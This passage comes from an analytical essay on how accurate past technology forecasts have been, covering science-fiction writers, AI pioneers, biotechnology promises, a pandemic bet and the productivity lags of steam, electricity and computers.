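The hit rates are less certain than they appear in the table. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Arb also rated difficulty from 1 to 5, and surprisingly, Asimov and Clarke did better on their difficult predictions (48% and 58%) than on their predictions as a whole. Hindsight may explain this, because Arb labelled the highest level of difficulty "prescient", and a grader would hesitate to give that label to a failed prediction.

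Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* provides a small check on the right-or-wrong verdicts. Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had found, even after Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions to bring the scores closer together.

### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

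Luu would have refused to grade many of the predictions marked as right in Arb's spreadsheet. One was that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", which no outcome could contradict. Another was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable. Luu would also count near misses as misses, which would put Asimov's accuracy between 35% and 44%, depending on how many of the 14 unclear cases were near misses.

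Luu grants that Karnofsky's three writers did much better than the futurists he graded, even with near misses counted as wrong. So the two men disagree partly because they studied different people. Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, who had built their reputations on predicting sweeping change. Karnofsky's three were writing casually, and some of their correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting, such as Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel.

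Neither Karnofsky's assessment nor Luu's has a baseline. Karnofsky acknowledges that no clear benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one, and that others might read the same predictions differently. Luu's 7% success rate, though it sounds damning, would be excellent if each of the 59 predictions had only a one-in-fifty chance of coming true.

Luu asks whether a futurist's forecasts deserve belief, while Karnofsky asks whether forecasts of transformative AI deserve attention. A hit rate below one-half is a poor reason to believe any of a futurist's forecasts, but Karnofsky thinks a record like Asimov's, and possibly even one like Heinlein's, is enough to justify attention. Someone could accept both conclusions. Muehlhauser's doubt about whether old forecasts resemble the ones that matter now applies here too, since a forecast that people will read documents on a telephone is much narrower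 than a forecast that the economy will be transformed.

Karnofsky expects modern AI forecasts to be more reliable than the writers' casual ones, because the AI forecasters spent thousands of hours on them, trained themselves in calibration and stated probabilities. Luu replies that probabilities help only when they come from knowledge of the subject. He argues that the result of the main report Karnofsky relies on depends heavily on the future price of computing, which someone without deep expertise in computer hardware had to guess. A percentage calculated from such a guess is no better supported than the guess itself.

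### What the better forecasters had in common

Patrick Dixon, a business author, scored 10%, the highest of the futurists Luu could score. The physicist Michio Kaku, who had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his 1997 book *Visions*, scored 3% on the part Luu read. Luu couldn't score others on the list because their predictions were too vague or too few had come due.

Luu found that most of them applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew little about the subjects themselves, were too certain, and did not go back over their mistakes. Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would get much cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but people bought mobile phones instead. The physicist Gerard O'Neill did study earlier futurists' mistakes. He decided that they had underrated spaceflight, so he wrongly predicted many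 space colonies by about 2010.

For comparison, Luu looked at people whose predictions he remembered as good. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and scored 4.5 out of nine. In memos from the 1990s that were later released through a court case, Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. Yegge and the executives knew their subjects in depth, had a lot of inside information and criticised their own errors. When Luu reviewed Yegge's predictions, Yegge said that people were scoring him too generously.

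The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23 by waiting for someone to make an extreme claim and betting against it. One of his bets was that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, which he won by a month. The method works, but a forecaster who uses it can't predict radical change until the change is nearly certain.

The advice to know the subject is sensible, but Yegge and the Microsoft executives are weak evidence for it. Luu picked them because he remembered them as accurate, so he may have overlooked equally knowledgeable people who were wrong. Luu himself gives the example of Steve Ballmer, the head of Microsoft, who had information as good as his predecessors' and still said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining a significant market share. The comparison with the futurists is also uneven, because Yegge was not looking as far ahead as many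 of them, and the Microsoft memos gave no dates, so Luu judged them by whether their general vision was right.

### The AI pioneers and their critics

Several founders of AI made overly optimistic forecasts despite their deep knowledge of the field. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, suggested that a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction did not come true until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

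The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these hopes from 1965 onwards, arguing that early successes on narrow tasks did not show a path to general intelligence because people rely on practical know-how that they can't write down as rules. In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill added that methods which worked on small problems failed on large ones because the number of possibilities exploded. Both were largely right about the programs of their time. Their objections were weaker as forecasts of what machines could ever do, since later neural networks learned much of this know-how from examples rather than written rules. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses both the Dartmouth conference and Dreyfus's criticism as case studies in judging such claims.

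In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind those neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Software has since matched them at reading some kinds of scan, so his forecast about capability was partly right. His advice about training also depended on reading scans being nearly all of the job and on hospitals quickly handing that work over to software.

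Sceptics and pessimists have also made badly wrong forecasts. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go, and a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Luu recounts that Ehrlich later changed this to "1970s and 1980s" and eventually denied having made predictions at all. Luu also looked informally at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists.

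The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made his forecasts much easier to check. In January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight with dates up to 2050, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* he began grading them every year. Like Kurzweil, he grades his own predictions, but readers can follow each verdict while the evidence is still recent.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

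According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years off. Armstrong and Sotala tested this claim in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range.

Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). An even spread over the following fifty years would put about 20% in any ten-year band, so the forecasts cluster somewhat, though most fall outside the 16-to-25-year range. A rival theory is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be used to test it fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

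Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. The research group AI Impacts found that the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, and its *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that Armstrong and Sotala agree. The public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the analysis had instead used a nearly random mixture, which included experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who listened to experts. When AI Impacts plotted the predictions made since 2000 by AI researchers, specialists in AGI, futurists and others, the groups looked fairly different. It did not redo the original analysis, so whether experts predict any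 better remains open.

The database also over-represents people with something exciting to announce. It counts a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie as a single prediction, although the survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public forecasts from before 1980. Most respondents were right not to expect human-level AI by 2014.

Events since 2012 have weakened the joke that AI is always twenty years away. In 2010, Shane Legg made a typical twenty-year forecast, and when Hassabis repeated it in 2026 the date was still about 2030, not 2046. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also gives 2030 as the median date in Armstrong and Sotala's data, so roughly half of those predictions have not yet come due. Progress in AI since 2012 has made the dates look more plausible, though it has not yet shown any of them to be right. Their resemblance to earlier failures was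 never strong evidence against them, because if AI does arrive, a twenty-year forecast made twenty years earlier will have been correct.

Armstrong and Sotala's advice to put much wider margins on any date for AI does not depend on the faulty comparison. They expect poor forecasts because experts judge best when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody forecasting the first human-level AI gets such feedback. They also found that experts' dates were commonly 50 years apart, which means that at least one expert in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more.

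## What happened to forecasts about biotechnology

Many forecasts of human-level AI are for dates still in the future, but forecasters of biotechnology named dates that have now passed, and some of the technologies they described are in use. This makes it possible to check whether each technology was possible, arrived on time, spread and had the predicted consequences.

### Birth outside the womb

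In the history written by Haldane's imaginary undergraduate, the first child is born by ectogenesis, or development outside the womb, in 1951. France adopts the technique and is producing 60,000 children a year by 1968, despite a papal bull against it in 1960. By 2073, when the student is writing, women give birth to fewer than 30% of British children. Each generation descends from a small number of selected men and women, and the student credits this selection with more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft.

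No child has yet developed entirely outside the womb. The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which eggs are fertilised outside the body, was born in England in 1978, and IVF accounted for about one in 32 British births in 2023. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia treats Haldane's vision as foreshadowing IVF, but doctors transfer an IVF embryo to a womb after a few days. For late pregnancy, a team in Philadelphia reported in 2017 that it had kept premature lambs alive in bags of fluid for up to four weeks. No technique yet exists for the months in between, and Progress Educational Trust's *JBS Haldane and the birth of IVF* (2023) calls full ectogenesis a distant prospect.

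The forecast was therefore wrong about the date, spread and consequences of ectogenesis, and it is still unclear whether full ectogenesis is possible. It may be harsh to treat 1951 as a sincere prediction. Lancaster University's *Ectogenesis* points out that the date comes from a fictional essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate". In his own voice, though, Haldane called ectogenesis neither impossible nor improbable, and said that recent scientific work already foreshadowed every practical advance he had predicted.

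His other biological forecasts were mixed. He expected chemists to isolate the ovarian hormone whose loss brings on the menopause, and doctors to treat women with it. Researchers isolated an oestrogen within a decade, and companies were selling hormone therapy by the 1940s, although it did not prolong youth as he had hoped. The student's essay also describes a future in which fertiliser and crossbreeding have little more to offer, and an engineered alga doubles wheat yields from 1940 onwards. But world wheat yields have roughly tripled since 1961, mainly through those two methods.

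### The genome and the clinic

The leaders of the Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, forecast its progress well. The project began in 1990 with a target date of 2005. In 1998 they brought the date forward to 2003, and the project finished in April of that year.

In May 1999 Francis Collins, the Human Genome Project's American leader, gave a lecture on what sequencing the human genome would do for medicine. The published version, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), describes a hypothetical visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes 15 genetic tests. His estimated risk is 2.5 times the average for coronary artery disease and six times the average for lung cancer. His doctor prescribes preventive drugs matched to his genes, and the news about lung cancer persuades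 him to stop smoking.

Collins made similar forecasts elsewhere. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) expected genetic prediction of disease and drug response to reach the medical mainstream "in the next decade or so". An adapted version by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, added forecasts that by 2020 doctors would routinely use genetics to predict patients' responses to many drugs, new gene-based drugs would be arriving for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness, and laboratories would probably take a molecular fingerprint of every tumour to guide treatment. According to *Why Sequencing the Human Genome Failed to Produce Big Breakthroughs in Disease*, Collins said in 2000 that people might see "a complete transformation" in another 15 or 20 years.

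Genetic tests for common diseases went on sale before 2010, but they could not do what John's tests did. Some of the genes in his results were hypothetical, and the lecture relied on the assumption that a handful of genes could shift a person's risk several-fold. Researchers instead found that most common diseases involve hundreds or thousands of variants, nearly all with tiny effects. Nina Paynter and colleagues (2010) took 101 variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease and tested them in about 19,000 women followed for 12 years. The variants added nothing useful to standard predictions. Wade (2010), in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, concluded that the search for the genetic causes of common illnesses was nearly back where it started.

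The forecast about John's behaviour also did badly, and better tests would not have fixed it. When Gareth Hollands and colleagues pooled the available trials in 2016, they found no evidence that telling people their genetic risks led them to stop smoking, eat better or exercise more.

The forecast about tumours came closest to being right. Oncologists now routinely test several kinds of cancer for mutations that existing drugs can target. John Marquart and colleagues estimated that the share of Americans with advanced cancer who benefited from such drugs rose from 0.7% in 2006 to 4.9% in 2018. That is a sevenfold increase in 12 years, but about 19 in 20 patients still did not benefit. In diabetes, the drugs that changed treatment most were based on a gut hormone that researchers had identified before the genome project began.

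Some of the trouble was foreseeable. In a response to the lecture, the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control called John's case optimistic, because there was little investment in the studies needed to supply the data by 2010. Collins wrote that new drugs and gene therapies would generally need many more years of intensive research, and called untangling the genetics of common diseases a "formidable task". Yet in his forecast, John gets precise risk estimates for five such diseases only 11 years later.

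### Gene therapy from 1990 to 2023

Gene therapy treats disease by adding or altering genes in a patient's cells. In September 1990 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it to Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old whose immune system did not work because she lacked a working copy of one gene. She did well but kept taking a conventional drug for the condition, so the trial could not show how much the new genes had helped.

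In 1995 W. French Anderson, who had led that trial, wrote that he expected gene therapy to be in regular use against many ailments within twenty years. The same year, an expert panel advising the NIH found that no trial had yet clearly shown a benefit to patients. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer with a liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a corrective gene. Soon afterwards, Collins and colleagues wrote that the field had suffered "a series of disappointments" and had gone back to basic scientific questions. A French team restored the immune systems of several infants, but some of them developed leukaemia because the inserted DNA had switched on a cancer-causing gene.

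By 2015, Anderson's date, European regulators had approved a gene therapy for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Hardly anyone used it, and its maker later withdrew it. The same regulators approved one for DeSilva's disease in 2016, 26 years after her treatment. American regulators approved their first gene therapies for cancer and for inherited blindness in 2017. In November 2023 Britain became the first country to approve a treatment based on CRISPR, a gene-editing tool developed in 2012. The treatment, Casgevy, frees most patients with severe sickle cell disease from episodes of extreme pain for at least a year.

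Anderson was right that gene therapy could work but expected it to be in regular use too soon. Even available treatments have spread slowly. Casgevy has an American list price of $2.2 million, and patients need chemotherapy before receiving their edited cells. About 100,000 Americans have sickle cell disease, but Casgevy's maker, Vertex, said in spring 2025 that it had started collecting cells from only about 90 patients.

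CRISPR also shows why it is hard to credit a forecast that comes true late. Nobody in 1990 could have based a forecast on a tool invented 22 years later. Believers in gene therapy could reply that one of many possible routes was likely to work. This is a good defence of the claim that gene therapy was possible, but it does not help to predict when it would arrive.

### Cheap genomes and expensive drugs

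The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of reading one human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $525 in 2022, a factor of about 180,000. If the cost had halved every two years, as in the popular version of Moore's law in computing, it would have fallen by a factor of about 1,300. In 2004 the institute began funding work towards a $1,000 genome within ten years, and it estimates that the cost was close to that by the end of 2015.

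According to Collins and colleagues, most drug companies around 2000 expected genomics to supply most of their future drugs. The early results were poor. The economist Cockburn cites estimates that the industry's research spending worldwide rose from $30 billion in 1994 to $54 billion in 2004, while launches of new drugs fell from 40 a year to 26. Spending per launch therefore rose from $0.75 billion to about $2.1 billion. This comparison is rough, because it ignores inflation and drugs launched in 2004 came mostly from research done years earlier. But the number of new drugs per dollar of research had been falling since long before genomics. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that, adjusted for inflation, it had halved about every nine years since 1950.

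Cheap sequencing did not make drugs cheap, partly because most of the cost of developing a drug is not for sequencing. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, usually because they harm patients or don't help them enough. Sequencing can give researchers more ideas to test, but it doesn't by itself show which will work in people.

| Forecast | Possible? | On time? | Spread? | Stated consequences? |
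|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth outside the womb from 1951 | Unknown | No | No | No |
| Genetic prediction and tailored drugs in ordinary care by 2010–2020 | Partly | Tests yes, useful predictions mostly no | In some cancers | Large for a minority |
| Gene therapy in regular use by 2015 | Yes | No | Very little | Large for few patients |
| A $1,000 genome by 2014, and many new drugs from genomics | Yes | About a year late | Widely in research | Not on the scale expected |

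The only forecast with a nearly correct date was about a measurable quantity that was already falling, which fits Albright's explanation of why computing was easier to forecast than other fields. The forecasts that got the timing wrong depended on how human bodies would respond, and there was no comparable trend for that.

### The "myth of the biotech revolution"

Nightingale and Martin (2004), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, argued that governments, consultants and academics had all believed in a biotechnology revolution for which there was little evidence. They reasoned that if biotechnology were transforming medicine, outputs should have grown at least as fast as research spending, but they found that a range of outputs had grown more slowly. They concluded that medicinal biotechnology was following the same slow, incremental path as earlier technologies, and that policies that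 assumed rapid gains in health and regional growth were therefore mistaken. Hopkins, Martin and colleagues (2007), in a paper with the same title, extended the argument to clinical practice and the organisation of the industry and reached the same conclusion.

Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true*, reviewed Collins's lecture twenty years later and concluded that its predictions had not come true. They thought the lecture had set the pattern for two decades of claims about precision medicine, which means fitting treatment to a patient's genes and other characteristics. They argued that common diseases have too many small genetic causes for the plan to work as described, and that spending money and attention on genomics leaves less for simpler measures that are known to improve health. They asked for fewer promises and more debate.

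Defenders of biotechnology reply that the sceptics checked too early, and their best example is cystic fibrosis. Collins helped to find the gene responsible in 1989, and in his 1999 lecture he mentioned trials of sodium phenylbutyrate, a drug that seemed to help the faulty protein reach the surface of cells. That drug never became a treatment for the disease, but in 2019 American regulators approved a combination of drugs that works partly by getting the protein to the cell surface. About 90% of patients have a mutation it can treat. The forecast was right in its general direction, though not in its details, and the treatment came thirty years after the gene was discovered.

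The figures for the whole industry have also improved. The United States approved 20 new drugs in 2005, which prompted talk of a drought, but that was near the low point, and it approved 50 in 2024. Scannell and other researchers reported in 2020 that the long decline in new drugs per research dollar had stopped around 2010. Genetics probably contributed to the improvement. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs whose targets had support from human genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as those without it. Cockburn, Stern and Zausner go further and call progress in biopharmaceuticals over 30 to 40 years impressive "by any measure", pointing to falling death rates in the United States. Death rates are weaker evidence, since they also fell because people smoked less and took older drugs for blood pressure.

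Successes are easy to pick in hindsight, so a fair list would include failures too. Researchers found the gene for Huntington's disease in 1993, and thirty years later no approved drug slowed the disease. Linus Pauling and colleagues traced sickle cell disease to an abnormal protein in 1949, 74 years before the gene-editing treatment Casgevy was approved.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nightingale and Martin claimed that biotechnology would spread slowly, not that it would achieve nothing, and a success after thirty years is consistent with that. But the later successes do weaken the inference that a technology with few results after 15 years will have no large effects later.

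### Why the promises keep coming

Scholars in the sociology of expectations argue that inflated forecasts persist after so many disappointments because promises have effects whether or not they are accurate. A new technology has no users or sales, so its backers have to raise money based on what it might do in the future. Forecasts also help independent groups coordinate. If researchers, companies and regulators all expect gene therapy, scientists can train in it, suppliers can make the materials and officials can write the rules, each confident that the others will do their part.

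The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise becomes an obligation. Researchers announce that something is possible, funders put it on their agenda, and the researchers then have to deliver it. If they fall short, they can recast the promise as a list of problems that need more work and funding. Rivals can't easily avoid making similar promises, because a modest proposal looks poor beside an ambitious one.

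Stem cell research followed this pattern in the early 2000s. According to BioEdge, a news service on bioethics, scientists seeking government support used the prospect of dramatic and rapid progress as one of their main selling points, and Californians voted for $3 billion over ten years. Less exciting work can get less support. The studies that would have shown whether genetic tests helped patients like John had neither the large budget nor the deadline of the genome project.

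Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. The $1,000 genome was both a forecast and a funding target, and the grants attached to it helped to achieve it, so it is a poor test of anyone's foresight. Because forecasts can attract funding, one made by someone raising money can't be read simply as a report of what they believe, although a conflict of interest does not make the forecast false.

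The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that people who know a technology's research results but not how shaky they are, such as programme managers and investors, tend to be the most certain about it. Researchers see the weaknesses at first hand, and people committed to a rival approach look for them. Collins does not fit this pattern neatly, since he was a leading gene hunter as well as the head of a programme.

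### The bet on a biological disaster

Frightening forecasts about biotechnology are no easier to settle. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the effects of an attack. He reasoned that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and that regulation would be about as effective as the drug laws. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him, arguing that people overrate the probability of disasters they can easily imagine. Long Now's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* gives the stakes as $400.

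Covid-19 then killed well over a million people in the second half of 2020 alone. Rees had won the bet if the virus came from a laboratory accident, but not if it spread naturally from animals. Rees (2021) returned to the bet in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* while the winner was still undecided. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that the two had not written rigorous criteria because neither had expected the cause to be so unclear. In 2022 they adopted a question from the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not.

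None of the agencies did, so Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved as "No" and Pinker won the bet. The science writer Ridley, who favours the laboratory theory, had complained beforehand that the criterion depended on what bureaucracies said rather than on the facts. Most of the agencies had expressed no view, China's was never likely to accuse a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England had ceased to exist. Ridley also asked both men what they believed. Rees thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6, which meant he thought Rees had probably been right.

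Later evidence has not settled how COVID-19 began. In June 2025 an expert group advising the WHO concluded that the weight of available evidence suggested that the virus spread from animals, but the organisation's head said that all hypotheses must still be considered. In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members later wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin.

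Even a proven laboratory accident would have supported only part of Rees's case. He was especially worried about lone individuals with the outlook of people who write computer viruses, and an accident at a state research institute would be little evidence about the danger they pose. The bet also doesn't show how likely either man thought the event was, since Rees could have accepted it to draw attention to a risk he put well below 50%.

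*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI system could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical knowledge, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted a set of safeguards.

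Most participants expected AI to reach that score only after 2030, but the institute and its partners found that a model released in April 2025 had already done so. The forecast of capability was therefore too slow by at least five years. The forecast of risk is much harder to test. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 97% if it is 0.3%, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish the two. A score on a written test also does not show what someone could do in a laboratory with the model's help, and the dispute over Covid suggests that even a real epidemic might not settle the question.

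### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He wrote that this might include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, so the forecast has no fixed calendar date.

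Amodei argues that AI would act as a biologist who designs and directs experiments, not just as a tool for analysing data. He thinks much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, such as sequencing and CRISPR, that make many others possible. Scientists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before they turned it into an editing tool. He takes this delay as a sign that there were more opportunities than talented researchers to pursue them, and that millions of capable AI researchers could make such discoveries at at least ten times the present rate.

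He accepts that cells and animals grow at their own speed, that data can be scarce, and that trials and regulation take time. But he thinks intelligence can find ways around many of these limits. Trials are slow partly because most drugs have weak effects that show up only in large groups of patients. A drug that works very well needs less testing, and the Covid vaccines went through trials and received approval in under a year.

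Critics such as Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for cheaper and faster clinical trials, think human testing is the tighter constraint. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test in people. If AI cut the discovery time to nothing, the total would fall from 12 years to seven, which is less than twice as fast. However, the time spent on testing delays each drug without limiting how many arrive, because companies can test many at once. If AI also raised the success rate in trials from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs.

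AI would help drug development most by improving predictions of what will work in people. Scannell and Jim Bosley showed in 2016 that a small improvement in how well laboratory tests predict results in patients can help more than testing ten times as many compounds. But the data for learning to make such predictions come largely from human trials. An early review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues in 2024 found that drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90% of the time. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, they succeeded about 40% of the time, close to the historical average.

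Results since then have been mixed. In June 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of a drug for a fatal lung disease, having used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, lung function improved in patients on the highest dose and declined in those on a placebo, but the trial had only 71 patients. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an AI model directing an automated laboratory had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, which suggests that some experiments can go faster. But the company Recursion dropped its lead drug in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Hassabis, who also runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs, had hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026.

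Regulation has proved more flexible than some critics expected, at least for rare and deadly diseases. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone, about six months after they began designing it. American regulators took a week to approve its use and have since proposed a route for approving similar treatments without a conventional large trial. This route would not help much with Alzheimer's disease, where researchers have to wait years to see whether healthy people decline. Nobody could observe a lifespan of 150 years within a decade of any treatment, so that part of Amodei's forecast would have to be judged by indirect measures of ageing.

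## How long earlier technologies took to change economies

Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took decades to raise output measurably across a whole economy, even though they didn't need the trials on people that help make medicine slow to change. Their histories are the most direct evidence of how quickly a technology transforms a society once it works.

### Steam power

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam then added to the growth of British output per worker. He used growth accounting, which counts the gains from workers having more of the new equipment and from the equipment providing cheaper power. He calculated the first gain by multiplying the equipment's share of national income by the growth in equipment per worker. Between 1870 and 1910, income from steam engines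 was 2.2% of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Extra engines therefore added about 0.09 percentage points a year to growth (0.022 × 3.9), and cheaper power added another 0.05. The totals below also include railways.

| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
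| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth in output per worker during the classic Industrial Revolution. Crafts put the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect at about 80 years in an earlier version of his paper, and at "about a hundred" in the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004). Compounded over 150 years, steam's contributions in the table raise output per worker by only about 23%.

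Early steam engines were often not worth buying. In 1830 steam had only just matched water as a source of power in Britain. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that high-pressure engines did with 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. High-pressure engines were not profitable in textile mills until the 1840s, when better boilers became available. Much of the lag was therefore the time engineers needed to improve the technology. The largest gains came within about thirty years of the better boilers.

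These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the savings from factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks such benefits were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would make the late peak more pronounced. The estimates also don't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since people would have invested in something else.

The Industrial Revolution is an awkward yardstick for AI. Britain's total factor productivity, its output for given amounts of labour and capital, grew by just 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1831. A forecast that AI will match the Industrial Revolution could mean either a change as slow as that or the enormous cumulative change of the following two centuries.

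### Electric factories

New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach half. Devine (1983) put the motors' share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

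*Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

David's explanation concerns the layout of factories. A single large steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built several floors around it, as History News Network recounts. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But the new layout required a new building, and few owners would scrap a factory that still worked. Engineers also had to learn how to design the new plants,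 and managers had to train workers and give them more discretion.

Economists call such spending complementary investment, because the new machine is worth little without it. Firms pay for it before they see the benefit, so productivity can look poor during the transition. Regulation can add to the delay. From 1865 Britain limited steam vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads and required someone to walk ahead of them. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles from these rules until 1896.

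Electricity was probably not the only cause of the economic changes of the 1920s. Mass immigration to the United States had ended and wages had risen, which gave factory owners another reason to reorganise.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth picked up about eight years later. Crafts, using figures from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, reports that American output per worker outside farming grew by 1.54% a year in 1991–95 and 2.43% a year in 1996–2001. The contribution of computing and telecommunications to that growth rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole acceleration.

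Crafts thinks the earlier disappointment was misplaced. Even in 1974–90 these technologies added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth, more than steam did in any period. He attributes only about 0.2 points of the difference to the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. He suggests that the true paradox may be that people expected so much of computers. The faster growth ended in the mid-2000s, so its peak lasted about a decade.

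### What the lags can and cannot show

| Technology | Starting point | Largest measured effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity in American factories | Generating stations, early 1880s | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers in the United States | First commercial computers, 1951 | From 1996 | About 45 years |

The lags depend heavily on the starting point. Measuring from the first microprocessor in 1971 would cut the computer's lag to 25 years, while measuring from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would lengthen steam's to about 140. For AI, one could start from the Dartmouth conference in 1956, the neural networks of 2012 or the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so a forty-year lag would end in 1996, 2052 or 2062.

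There are also only three cases, chosen because the technologies eventually mattered. They can suggest how long a successful technology takes to spread, but not how often a promising technology succeeds.

### Nuclear power and the stationary state

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". The technology worked, and the first nuclear power stations opened within a few years. But most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, so even free fuel would not have made the electricity free. In the early 1970s the commission expected about a thousand American reactors by 2000, but the country had 104 that year. Nuclear power now supplies about 9% of the world's electricity.

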